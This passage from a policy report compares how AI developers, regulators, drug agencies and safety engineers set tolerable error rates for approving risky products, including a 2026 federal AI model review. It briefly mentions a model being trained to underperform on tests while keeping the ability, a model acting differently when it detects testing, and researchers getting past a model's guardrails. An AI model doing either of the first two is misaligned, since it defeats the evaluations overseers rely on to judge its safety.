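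The law also gives developers a reason to be vague, because it penalises broken promises without prescribing their content. The attorney general could check and enforce a promise to keep α below 1%, but a company can hardly break a promise of "acceptable" risk. Any legislature that takes this approach will create the same incentive, and the remedy is to require every developer to commit to a number.

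New York's legislature passed a stronger rule in 2025. The original RAISE Act would have barred a developer from deploying a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Courts could have decided what was unreasonable, and over several cases they might have developed something like a standard. The 2026 amendments dropped the ban, which left developers to judge what risk was acceptable. They also brought the law close to California's and added an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

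Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law, SB 315. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) counts three states with such laws. ARI considers the laws a necessary step but finds they don't guarantee that a developer's framework is adequate.

### The federal review of new models

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government systems, decides which models qualify, in consultation with other officials.

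Within the same 60 days, officials were to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The NSA's threshold determines which models the government would like to see early, not which models may be released. The order contains no test of whether such a model is safe to release afterwards, and it sets no error level for either decision. The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so it would miss a model that could help someone make a biological weapon unless that model was also good at hacking.

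Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive that led within 90 minutes to the worldwide suspension of its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy later filed to obtain the framework's release, the department relied on an export-control power never before used to control access to an AI model. PBS reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with White House officials on the day of the directive, after researchers found a way past Fable 5's guardrails. The department first restored Mythos 5 to a limited group, roughly 100 organisations according to Quartz (2026), and lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

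In this report's terms, Anthropic had approved the two models, and the government reversed that approval for 18 days. Without the government's criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the suspension corrected a false approval or was a false refusal.

Later in June, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", as Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI restricted the model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had vetted.

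In July, the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies coordinate fixes for software flaws. A few days later, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the government had begun to decide who could use the newest models. One of its anonymous sources expected that future limited rollouts would need explicit government approval of each partner. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, called all engagement voluntary, and told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies."

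Officials finished the voluntary framework by their August 1 deadline. A White House official confirmed this to CBS News on August 3 but gave no details. On August 4, the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to it. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House would not make it public. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the discussions had mostly excluded smaller companies and open-source developers.

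Protect Democracy sued on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act. A week later, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. In their letter, which Semafor obtained, they argued that the government has a "fundamental responsibility to share the parameters" of its review.

The government answered the lawsuit in a letter dated October 30, and reports of it followed in November. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, summarises the letter and its accompanying index. The government found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them, including the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated July 31. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the government refused despite a September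 agreement with Protect Democracy.

The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified national security information. In August, an official had defended keeping it private by saying that the government doesn't broadcast everything that is unclassified. The letter instead warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds in the documents it reviewed.

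The same index helps test the White House's claim that it doesn't approve releases. It describes 28 records, dated June 25 to September 17, as messages telling AI companies which trusted partners were cleared for early access to a covered model. The government drew these partners from customer lists it had received in confidence. So the companies may have proposed the names, but the government told them who was cleared.

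This is compatible with the companies deciding when to release a model to the public. It fits less well with the claim that they alone decide the *scope* of a release, because the scope of a limited release is its list of users. The June directive to Anthropic was also not voluntary. But ARI's claim that the administration is "regularly preventing" releases goes further than the public record, which contains one compulsory suspension and one requested restriction.

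### What a secret pass mark does to estimates of α

Companies publish the adjectives they use to describe their thresholds, and readers can look at how they have applied them. But the NSA's benchmark and threshold are classified, and the public doesn't know what the government does when a result is unclear.

The lawsuit would not fill this gap even if it succeeded. Protect Democracy has asked for the text of the framework and the legal authority behind it, and has said it doesn't seek the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The framework might reveal who decides and what the default is, but the pass mark would stay secret.

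An outsider could try to estimate α from the government's record, but a short record provides little evidence. Suppose the government reviews 20 models, approves them all, and none turns out to be unsafe. If one model in ten is unsafe, a reviewer who approved everything without looking would have a 12% chance of the same record (0.9^20), so the record is consistent even with an α of 100%. If half of all models were unsafe, that reviewer's chance would be about one in a million, and the record would be strong evidence of skill. The inference depends almost entirely on the base rate of unsafe models, which is also unknown, and it assumes that the public would find out about every unsafe model.

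It is reasonable for the government to keep its test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on them while keeping the underlying ability, so secrecy can lower α. The questions might also teach people how to attack computer systems. But the government could still publish how often its test misses a model with the ability in question, since that figure seems unlikely to help anyone cheat.

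Nobody outside the process can check whether the NSA has made a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and judge models against it, and proposes that independent research centres assess the evaluations. Secrecy also hides changes in the standard. If the government relaxed its threshold because a Chinese rival had caught up, the public would see only that more models were passing.

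Developers that have not seen the rules also can't work out how many tests to run, or how large a margin to leave, because they don't know the limit. The large companies that attended the August meeting are better placed to do this.

A signatory to the EU's Code has to describe whether and how governments influence its decisions to proceed with a model. American signatories therefore have to give the AI Office at least an outline of Washington's role, so European officials may learn something about the American process that Americans can't.

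### Who should set the standard

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of GovAI, argues that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds, which are direct limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. Many of the people who would die in a catastrophe never used the model or earned anything from it. They have not agreed to the risk, and a company has no authority to accept it on their behalf. A public body that answers to them has a better claim to make that decision.

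The three researchers advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Like the Frontier Model Forum, they think estimates of risk are still too unreliable to base release decisions on directly. They don't recommend that companies wait for regulators.

Capability thresholds derived from a risk threshold can be unreliable, as an invented example shows. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. Suppose also that 200 people a year attempt one, and that without AI each has a one in 100,000 chance of success. The capability threshold is then a 50% increase in each attacker's chance, to 1.5 in 100,000. If only 20 people make the attempt, the threshold is a 500% increase, and if 2,000 do, it is a 5% increase. A hundredfold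 uncertainty about the number of attackers therefore creates a hundredfold uncertainty about how much the model may help each one.

In this example, a developer can measure how much its model helps a novice, probably better than any government can. An intelligence agency is more likely to know how many people are trying to build weapons. Choosing 0.1 points as the acceptable increase does not depend on expertise.

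The case for leaving the decision to developers rests on expertise and speed. ARI, which wants binding regulation, concedes that developers have the deepest technical knowledge. Protect Democracy's complaint describes new frontier models arriving every few weeks or months, far faster than most agencies write rules. Delay also risks losing ground to foreign competitors. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, wrote "This is how you lose the AI race" when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model close to the American frontier in July.

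These are good reasons to let developers design the tests, but much weaker reasons to let them choose the error rate. A new way of attacking a model can make a test obsolete in a week, but it doesn't change how often the public should tolerate the release of an unsafe model. A regulator could set α and revise it every few years while the tests changed every month.

Developers also have a conflict of interest, because they receive the revenue from a release but bear only part of the harm if it goes wrong. Protect Democracy notes that two of the leading companies are reportedly preparing stock market listings that could be among the largest in history, after which a delayed model would concern shareholders.

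Governments also have conflicts of interest. The NSA director decides which models are covered, and coverage leads a developer to offer the government early access to a model with strong cyber abilities. An agency that values this access has a reason to set the threshold low. A low threshold would miss fewer dangerous models, but the agency would be choosing it for reasons that have little to do with public safety. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, adds that this administration has a record of playing companies off against one another and of retaliating against AI companies that refused some uses of their technology. Allen writes for Protect Democracy, the plaintiff, but the concern applies to any government that both regulates AI companies and buys from them.

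The legitimacy argument therefore supports regulators only when they speak for the public, meaning that a legislature gave them their power, people can read their rules, and courts can overturn their decisions. Protect Democracy argues that the federal framework meets none of these conditions, because Congress can't oversee terms it hasn't seen and courts can't review action they can't identify. If that is right, a secret threshold set by officials has little more democratic authority than one set by a company. The company's threshold may even be easier to criticise, because its framework is public.

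ARI's August 2026 blueprint tries to meet these conditions. It would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 calculations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would publish a framework covering five kinds of risk, and a federal regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks. ARI wants developers to have "real input" but sees that as "different from authorship". Government examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework and, separately, whether the framework is good enough. The regulator could later share the first task with accredited private firms but would always keep the second.

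The blueprint settles the burden of proof more clearly than any law now in force. If anyone disputes whether a safeguard is adequate, development or deployment stops until the dispute is resolved. For emergency orders, the burden falls on the government. It could halt a developer's work at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court, where it would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The two routes therefore have different error rates, since the same uncertain evidence could stop a model in an ordinary review but not in an emergency. This difference is defensible because an emergency power is easier to abuse.

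Stopping at every dispute could also hold up many safe models. Suppose five examiners each review one of the five kinds of risk, and each wrongly disputes 5% of adequate safeguards. If their mistakes are independent, 23% of safe models would be held up by at least one of them. The harm would depend on how quickly the regulator resolved disputes, and ARI proposes no deadline for that.

ARI would also forbid the regulator from accepting a lower safety margin than in the previous cycle. This would protect the standard from lobbying and competitive pressure. But a regulator that set the margin far too high in its first year, when it knew least, could not lower it without new legislation until the scheme expired after nine years.

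The blueprint is stronger on legitimacy and conflict of interest than either the developers' frameworks or the secret federal review. The regulator's knowledge would depend on whether the government can hire enough people who understand the models. ARI wants each developer to express its thresholds as model behaviour or test results, which is an improvement on "acceptable", but the regulator would not have to state how often an unsafe model may pass.

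It would be better to split the decision. A public body acting under a published statute should set the tolerable harm rate and α, because both are judgements about how much risk other people must bear. Developers should propose the tests, because they know the models best, and someone who gains nothing from the release should decide whether the results meet the standard. The EU comes closest to this arrangement, and it could get closer without a new law if the AI Office asked each signatory what α its safety margin implies and published the answers.

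## How drug regulators set their error rate

Medicine already divides the work roughly this way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a public body, decides how strong the evidence for a new drug must be, and the company that wants to sell the drug runs the tests. The FDA usually asks for a trial that a drug with no effect would have at most a 2.5% chance of passing. For decades it generally wanted two such trials.

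For drug regulators, a false approval is the approval of a drug that doesn't work. The FDA calls α the Type I error rate. The 2.5% figure grew out of a statistician's rule of thumb, not from weighing the harm of a useless drug against the harm of a delayed cure.

### Where the 2.5% and the two trials came from

In *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925), the British statistician Ronald Fisher proposed calling a result significant if chance alone would produce one as extreme less than 5% of the time. He chose 5% for convenience, because for normally distributed data it corresponds to almost exactly two standard deviations from the mean. Fisher worked at an agricultural research station and regarded 5% as a low standard, good enough for deciding which results to ignore. A year later he added that a single significant result was not enough to establish a fact, which required that well-designed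 experiments rarely fail to reach this level.

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, the US Congress for the first time required companies to show that a drug works, not only that it is safe. The law requires evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that allows qualified experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug does what its label claims, but it sets no numerical error rate.

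The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2019) explains that the agency read the law as generally requiring at least two trials, each convincing on its own. The law's plural "investigations" supported that reading. The agency also had a scientific reason, since a second trial makes it much less likely that chance, bias or fraud accounts for the first one's result.

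The move from 5% to 2.5% is a smaller change than it looks, because Fisher's 5% covers surprising results in both directions. A drug that does surprisingly badly won't be approved, so only the favourable half, 2.5%, can lead to a false approval. An international guideline on trial statistics, which the FDA adopted in 1998, recommends 2.5% for one-sided tests so that a company can't double its α by choosing to test in only one direction.

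The FDA could therefore change the 2.5% without asking Congress, and its guidance documents don't bind companies or the agency. Congress did legislate on the number of trials. Since 1997 the law has allowed the FDA to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", and Congress left the agency to interpret that term.

### What a second trial does to the error rate

If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial, its chance of passing two independent trials is 0.025 × 0.025, or 1 in 1,600. A second trial also gives a useful drug another chance to fail. Companies usually plan a trial to have an 80% or 90% chance of detecting a real effect. At 90%, a useful drug passes both trials 81% of the time.

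The table compares this rule with a single trial at the usual level and with a single larger trial that has the same α as the pair. The last column assumes that one in ten drugs that reach this stage works.

| Rule | Useless drug approved (α) | Useful drug refused (β) | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial at 2.5% | 1 in 40 | 10% | 20% |
| Two trials at 2.5% each | 1 in 1,600 | 19% | 0.7% |
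| One larger trial at 0.0625% | 1 in 1,600 | 10% | 0.6% |

The larger trial needs about 1.9 times as many patients as one ordinary trial, slightly fewer than two ordinary trials, and fewer useful drugs fail it. It would be the better choice if chance were the only source of error, but the argument for two trials is mostly about design flaws. The FDA prefers trials that differ, because two identical ones can share a bias and give the same wrong answer. Suppose a shared flaw makes both trials come out positive for one useless drug in 100. Then α is about 1.1% instead of 0.0625%, 17 times as high.

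The 1 in 1,600 figure also holds only if the company ran just two trials. If it ran four on a useless drug and submitted the best two, the chance of at least two succeeding would be about 1 in 280. The FDA guards against this by counting every relevant trial, including the failures. A well-run trial that rules out any meaningful benefit can cast doubt on the successful ones.

### How the rate bends

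The two-trial rule always had exceptions. In 2019 the FDA was willing to rely on one large trial at many hospitals if it showed a very persuasive effect on deaths or other irreversible harm. After a trial has shown that a drug prevents deaths following a heart attack, doctors can hardly run a second trial that gives half the patients a placebo. When the agency relied on one trial, it often expected a lower p-value, meaning a result that chance alone would produce less often.

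For rare diseases and serious ones without a treatment, the FDA may accept a higher p-value if the company justifies the level in advance. One reason is that small trials can easily miss useful drugs. Suppose a trial can recruit only 60 patients, half of whom get the drug, and the drug's true effect is 0.6 standard deviations. With a p-value threshold (α) of 2.5%, the trial would miss this effect about 36% of the time. Raising α to 5% cuts that to 25%, and raising it to 10% cuts it to 15%. The FDA also cites patients and carers, many of whom say they would accept less certainty in return for earlier access. In February 2026 it went further, with draft guidance on treatments made for very few people, such as gene editing for a particular mutation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes the guidance.

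*Accelerated approval*, which the FDA introduced in 1992, lets a company win approval by showing an effect on a *surrogate endpoint*, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. Companies have often won accelerated approval with a single main trial, especially for cancer drugs, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*.

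The 2.5% error rate still applies, but only to the effect on the surrogate. Suppose one in five drugs that don't help patients still shrinks tumours, and that drugs that shrink tumours have a 90% chance of passing while the rest have a 2.5% chance. Drugs that don't help patients would then pass 20% of the time, eight times the nominal rate. When the FDA created the pathway, it conceded that surrogates introduce some uncertainty but didn't expect large numbers of ineffective drugs to reach the market.

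Confirmatory trials are the safeguard, but they can be slow. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. In 2019 a trial with about 1,700 women found no benefit, and the agency withdrew the approval in 2023, 12 years after granting it.

### One trial becomes the default

On February 18, 2026, FDA Commissioner Martin Makary and Vinay Prasad, then a senior official at the agency, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default for new drugs. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* notes that the law had not required two trials since 1997. Former FDA officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). The consumer newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills* pointed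 out that Makary and Prasad cited no evidence for their prediction of a surge in drug development.

The FDA's practice changed before its policy did. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to the new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024. From 2017 onwards, the most common number of studies supporting an approval was one. So the effective error rate had probably been rising for years while the official expectation stayed the same, though a count of studies doesn't measure how strong each one was.

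FDA's revised draft of *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, published in June 2026, describes two main ways to win approval with one trial. A company can combine an ordinary trial with strong confirmatory evidence, generally from trials of the same drug in a related disease or trials of similar drugs. Or it can run a "highly persuasive" trial, in which case the early-phase results that justified the trial may be enough confirmation. FDA staff can still recommend a second trial, for instance when participants in the first don't represent the people who would take the drug.

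Requiring one trial instead of two raises α from 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 40 if the confirmatory evidence screens out no useless drugs. α would stay at 1 in 1,600 only if just one in 40 of the useless drugs that passed the trial also had confirmatory evidence. If half of them had it, α would be 1 in 80, 20 times the old rate. Early-phase results are an especially weak filter, because almost every drug that reaches a large trial, useless or not, has some promising early results. This is a good reason to demand more of the trial itself when early-phase results serve as the confirmatory evidence. The FDA gives no estimate of α for a single trial supported by early-phase results or by other confirmatory evidence.

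The FDA acknowledges that 2.5% may be too lenient for a single trial when the drug was unlikely to work in the first place, for example because scientists don't understand the disease well. The first row of the table shows this base-rate problem, with 20% of approvals wrong. In such cases the FDA may expect a stricter level, which the draft leaves to be agreed case by case.

### What the Bayesian draft allows instead

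A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior distribution*, which describes what people believed about a drug's effect before the trial, and updates it with the trial's results. Regulators have usually insisted that trials analyzed this way also keep α at the conventional level. The tutorial *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (Lee, 2023) gives 2.5% as the typical one-sided value.

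In January 2026 the agency proposed more freedom in FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). A trial could succeed if the probability that the drug's effect exceeds some minimum, a, is greater than a required level, c. The draft offers three ways to choose these two numbers:

- The company can set them so that α stays at a given level, typically 2.5%.
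- It can read the probability directly. If the drug is 98% likely to work, there is a 2% chance that it doesn't, and the FDA and the company decide whether 2% is small enough for this disease.
- It can put a cost on approving a useless drug and on rejecting a useful one, and choose the rule with the lowest expected cost.

The second method replaces α with something close to the share of approvals that are wrong, and the two can differ greatly for the same trial. Suppose a company uses an earlier trial of the same size as the prior for a new one, and the earlier result was two standard errors better than no effect. If the required probability that the drug works is 97.5%, the new trial needs a result only 0.77 standard errors better than no effect. A useless drug would achieve that 22% of the time. But if the earlier trial fairly summarizes what people knew beforehand, the probability that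 the drug is useless is 2.5% when the combined evidence just reaches the required level.

Requiring α to stay at 2.5% in the new trial would discard the earlier evidence. The statistician Frank Harrell has argued against tying Bayesian decisions to α at all, because a decision-maker needs to know how likely this drug is to work. Ji (2026) reports this objection in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* and adds that the effect of combining the two approaches is not yet clear.

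But the 2.5% depends on the prior being a fair summary of the evidence. If the company ran five earlier trials and based its prior on only the best one, the figure would be badly wrong. The FDA therefore wants companies to fix and justify the prior before the trial, and to test how the design performs under pessimistic assumptions. It would drop the usual limit on α only by agreement with the company. It also suggests that sceptical priors could be appropriate where similar drugs have repeatedly failed, though these have not been standard practice.

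Arjas and Gasbarra propose that the regulator approve one prior and set the tolerated probability of a false claim that the drug works. The company would use its own prior, usually a more optimistic one, to decide when to abandon a hopeless trial. That way, the company seeking approval wouldn't also supply the assumptions used to grant it.

### When a company had to show the absence of harm

All of these numbers concern the risk of approving drugs that don't work. The FDA judges safety separately, by asking whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the intended use, and applies no general α to that judgement. International guidance suggests that about 1,500 people should have taken a drug intended for long-term use before it is approved. A side effect that affects one person in 5,000 would have a 74% chance of appearing in none of them.

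Diabetes drugs are an exception, because for 11 years the FDA set a numerical limit on a specific harm. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski pooled trials of rosiglitazone, a widely used drug for type 2 diabetes, and estimated that it raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. The FDA had approved the drug because it lowered blood sugar, which was supposed to protect patients, many of whom already had a high risk of heart disease.

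In December 2008 the FDA told companies to compare the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths among people taking a new diabetes drug with the rate in a control group. A ratio of 1 between the two rates means no added risk. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for this ratio had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run a further trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

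The limits of 1.8 and 1.3 are tolerable harm rates. The error rate comes from the confidence interval, because a drug whose true ratio is exactly at the limit has a 2.5% chance of producing an interval that lies entirely below it. Regulators presume a drug is unsafe until it is shown to be safe.

A company that wants a harmless drug to have a 90% chance of passing needs to observe about 122 heart attacks, strokes and deaths for the first limit, and about 611 for the second. The table shows how often drugs with different true risks would pass at each of those event counts.

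| True risk ratio | Passes the 1.8 limit before approval | Passes the 1.3 limit after approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.3 | 44% | 2.5% |
| 1.5 | 17% | less than 0.1% |
| 1.8 | 2.5% | less than 0.1% |

A drug that raised the risk by 30% could therefore reach the market 44% of the time and stay there until the second trial detected the risk, but useful drugs arrived sooner. If 2% of patients have one of these events each year, observing 122 events takes about 6,100 patient-years, and observing 611 takes about 30,500. The FDA also warned that an upper limit below 1.8 would not be reassuring if the best estimate was 1.5, so passing the numerical test did not guarantee approval.

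Companies ran a series of very large trials, and none of those completed by early 2020 found that a new drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Some found a lower risk, and in one, empagliflozin cut cardiovascular deaths by 38% among high-risk patients. In October 2018 the FDA's outside advisers voted 10 to 9 to keep the requirement, but the agency withdrew it in March 2020. In the draft that replaced it, the FDA asks for at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the drug, including enough older patients and people with heart or kidney disease, and no longer asks every company to rule out a particular risk ratio.

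The FDA's case was reasonable, because when no drug fails a test, the base rate of failure is probably low, and an expensive test prevents few false approvals. But the requirement may have kept the base rate low, if companies dropped risky drugs because they knew a large trial was coming. The trials also found effects they were not designed to detect. Saxagliptin passed the 1.3 limit easily, with an estimated ratio of 1.00 and an upper bound of 1.12, yet the same trial found 27% more hospital admissions for heart failure, which the main comparison did not count.

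### What carries over to AI models

The diabetes rule is a better pattern for AI release than the 2.5% error rate for effectiveness, because an AI developer, like the maker of a diabetes drug, has to show that something harmful is absent. Three features of drug regulation carry over well. A developer or regulator can state a limit and an error rate before testing begins, as the FDA did with its limit of 1.8 and 95% interval. The applicant can bear the burden of proof. Approval can come with a duty to keep looking for harm and to meet a stricter limit later. This last feature works best for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because nobody can recall downloaded weights the way the FDA can withdraw a drug from pharmacies.

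AI developers can use random assignment for only some of what they need to test. Drug researchers randomly give some patients the drug and others a placebo, so they can attribute a difference between the groups to the drug. An AI developer can test a single ability this way by giving a random half of its volunteers access to a model and comparing how far each half gets with a difficult laboratory task. But it can't test for the worst harms, such as an attack, by randomly assigning some countries to have the model. For those harms it has to rely on surrogates, and as with accelerated approval, a strict α on the surrogate doesn't limit the error rate for the harm itself.

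A drug also contains the same molecule in its fifth year of use as it did in the trial, whereas a developer may change a model's instructions, tools and safeguards within weeks of release. An error rate measured for one version of a model therefore doesn't automatically apply to the next. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which a drug can't do.

Finally, the FDA approves a drug for a defined group of patients, and companies can test it on people like them, but a general-purpose model has no such group. Its users include people who want it to do harm and will keep trying new methods until one works, so developers can learn little about them from a random sample of ordinary users. Patients with a fatal disease can also tell the FDA that they would accept a higher error rate for an earlier chance of treatment, and they would bear most of the consequences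 if the drug failed. But the potential victims of an AI-assisted attack have not agreed to a higher error rate.

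## How safety engineers set tolerable failure rates

People who live near a nuclear power station haven't agreed to its risks either. Engineers and regulators have still had to decide how often reactors, airliners and chemical plants may fail, and they have published many of the rates they chose.

Safety engineers use two numbers. The first is the *tolerable failure rate*, which corresponds to the tolerable harm rate. The second is the confidence with which someone must show that the system meets that rate. Only the second resembles α. If the test requires 95% confidence, a design exactly at the limit has at most a 5% chance of approval. A tolerable rate of one failure in a billion hours doesn't by itself limit how often assessors approve designs that fail more often than that.

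Safety engineers have been more explicit about the first number than the second.

| Field | Who set the limit | Tolerable failure rate | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner systems | British Civil Aviation Authority, later the US Federal Aviation Administration | 1 in a billion per flight hour, for each type of catastrophic failure | None stated |
| Core damage in US reactors | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | None stated |
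| Industrial risk to the British public | Health and Safety Executive | 1 death in 10,000 per year for the people most exposed | None stated |
| Simulated loss of reactor coolant | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 5% of simulated accidents | 95% |
| Electronic safety systems (IEC 61508) | International Electrotechnical Commission | 1 in 100 million per hour at the strictest level | 70% to 99%, depending on the evidence |

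### One failure in a billion flight hours

The aviation limit goes back to the certification of Concorde. According to FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, the British authority reached it in three steps:

1. Airliners were having about one severe accident per million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10% of those accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems. The authority reasoned that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.
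3. Checking that total would have meant adding up every hazard on the aircraft, which was impractical. The authority instead assumed that there were no more than 100 ways for the systems to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share, one in a billion per flight hour.

The first two figures were rough estimates from the accident record, and the 100 was a convenient assumption. The derivation doesn't include the cost of a crash or any measure of what passengers would accept. It is also sensitive to the number of failure conditions. If an aircraft had 1,000 of them, each exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause a severe accident every million hours, as often as all causes together had before Concorde.

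The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values because aircraft certified under them have proved acceptably safe in service. It warns that the values are not accident-rate goals. The limit is stricter for more severe failures. It is about once in 100,000 flight hours for a failure that might injure passengers, and about once in 10 million for one that might kill a few people.

The FAA expresses the confidence it requires as "convincing evidence" that a catastrophic failure will not occur during the life of the aircraft type. Aviation regulators thus describe α in words, as AI developers do. With rare exceptions, they also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. They generally refuse to accept a calculation as the only evidence.

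A manufacturer can still apply the wrong limit. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly counteract a flight-control system that wrongly pushed down the nose of its 737 MAX, so it rated that failure as less than catastrophic and allowed a single faulty sensor to trigger it. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress later told the FAA to put more emphasis on how manufacturers document failures and pilots' response times. Tightening the one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures would not have prevented the crashes, because Boeing had not applied that limit to the flight-control failure. An AI developer that underestimates how much a model could help an attacker would make the same kind of mistake.

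### The American nuclear goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its safety goals on the risks people already face. Under its 1986 policy, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to an average nearby resident's risk of prompt death from other accidents. The NRC uses the same percentage for cancer deaths among nearby residents. About one American in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, so the goal for prompt deaths comes to roughly one death per 2 million people per year. Many industry commenters had argued for 1%.

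NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces the target for the reactor itself to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the commission. The committee's first set of trial goals, proposed in 1980, included a limit of one large-scale fuel melt per 10,000 reactor-years. The committee doubted that anyone could show a much lower rate with great confidence, given the possibility of earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures, so it proposed a separate limit on how often a melt may lead to a large release of radioactivity. If melts occur at the proposed limit and the containment building fails in one melt out of 100, large releases happen once per million reactor-years, without anyone having to demonstrate a one-in-a-million rate for any one part of the plant.

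The committee also compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. For the same output from a nuclear plant, it proposed a limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two. Plants that met the limits would still have to make improvements that cost less than $1 million per cancer death averted, or $5 million per early death. The committee gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once.

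The NRC policy was not a regulation, so a plant doesn't automatically lose its licence by missing a goal. The operating record is long enough to test the target of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. In roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, at least five power reactors have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the American target, though many of those years came from older designs and countries with other rules.

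### Britain's two limits and the duty between them

Britain's figures came out of a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station, Sizewell B. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the country's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk for the public and Parliament to debate. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992.

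HSE distinguishes a *tolerable* risk from an *acceptable* one, which people take more or less as it is. People tolerate a risk in return for a benefit, provided that somebody controls it and reduces it where possible. HSE set the upper limit of tolerability at a one in 1,000 annual chance of death for workers and one in 10,000 for the public, with a stricter benchmark of one in 100,000 for people near a new nuclear station. It regards a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

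These limits also came from comparison with familiar risks. One in 1,000 was roughly the yearly risk of death for the most exposed workers in industries such as mining, and one in 10,000 was roughly the risk of dying in traffic.

Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under British case law, the operator can stop only when a further precaution would cost grossly more than the risk reduction is worth. A numerical limit alone gives a company no reason to improve after meeting it. Under ALARP, an AI developer couldn't justify omitting a cheap and effective safeguard by pointing out that its model already met the limit.

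HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended this framework beyond the nuclear industry. It also proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years at a given site.

### Where engineers state a confidence level

Reactor analysts state their confidence when they can run enough simulations. They use a computer model to check that the fuel would stay below a temperature limit if a reactor lost its coolant. Because many inputs are uncertain, they run the model repeatedly with values drawn at random. NRC staff accept a standard known as 95/95, which requires 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible runs stay below the limit. The tolerable failure rate and α are thus both 5%. A 5% failure rate is tolerable here only because the accident should be very rare.

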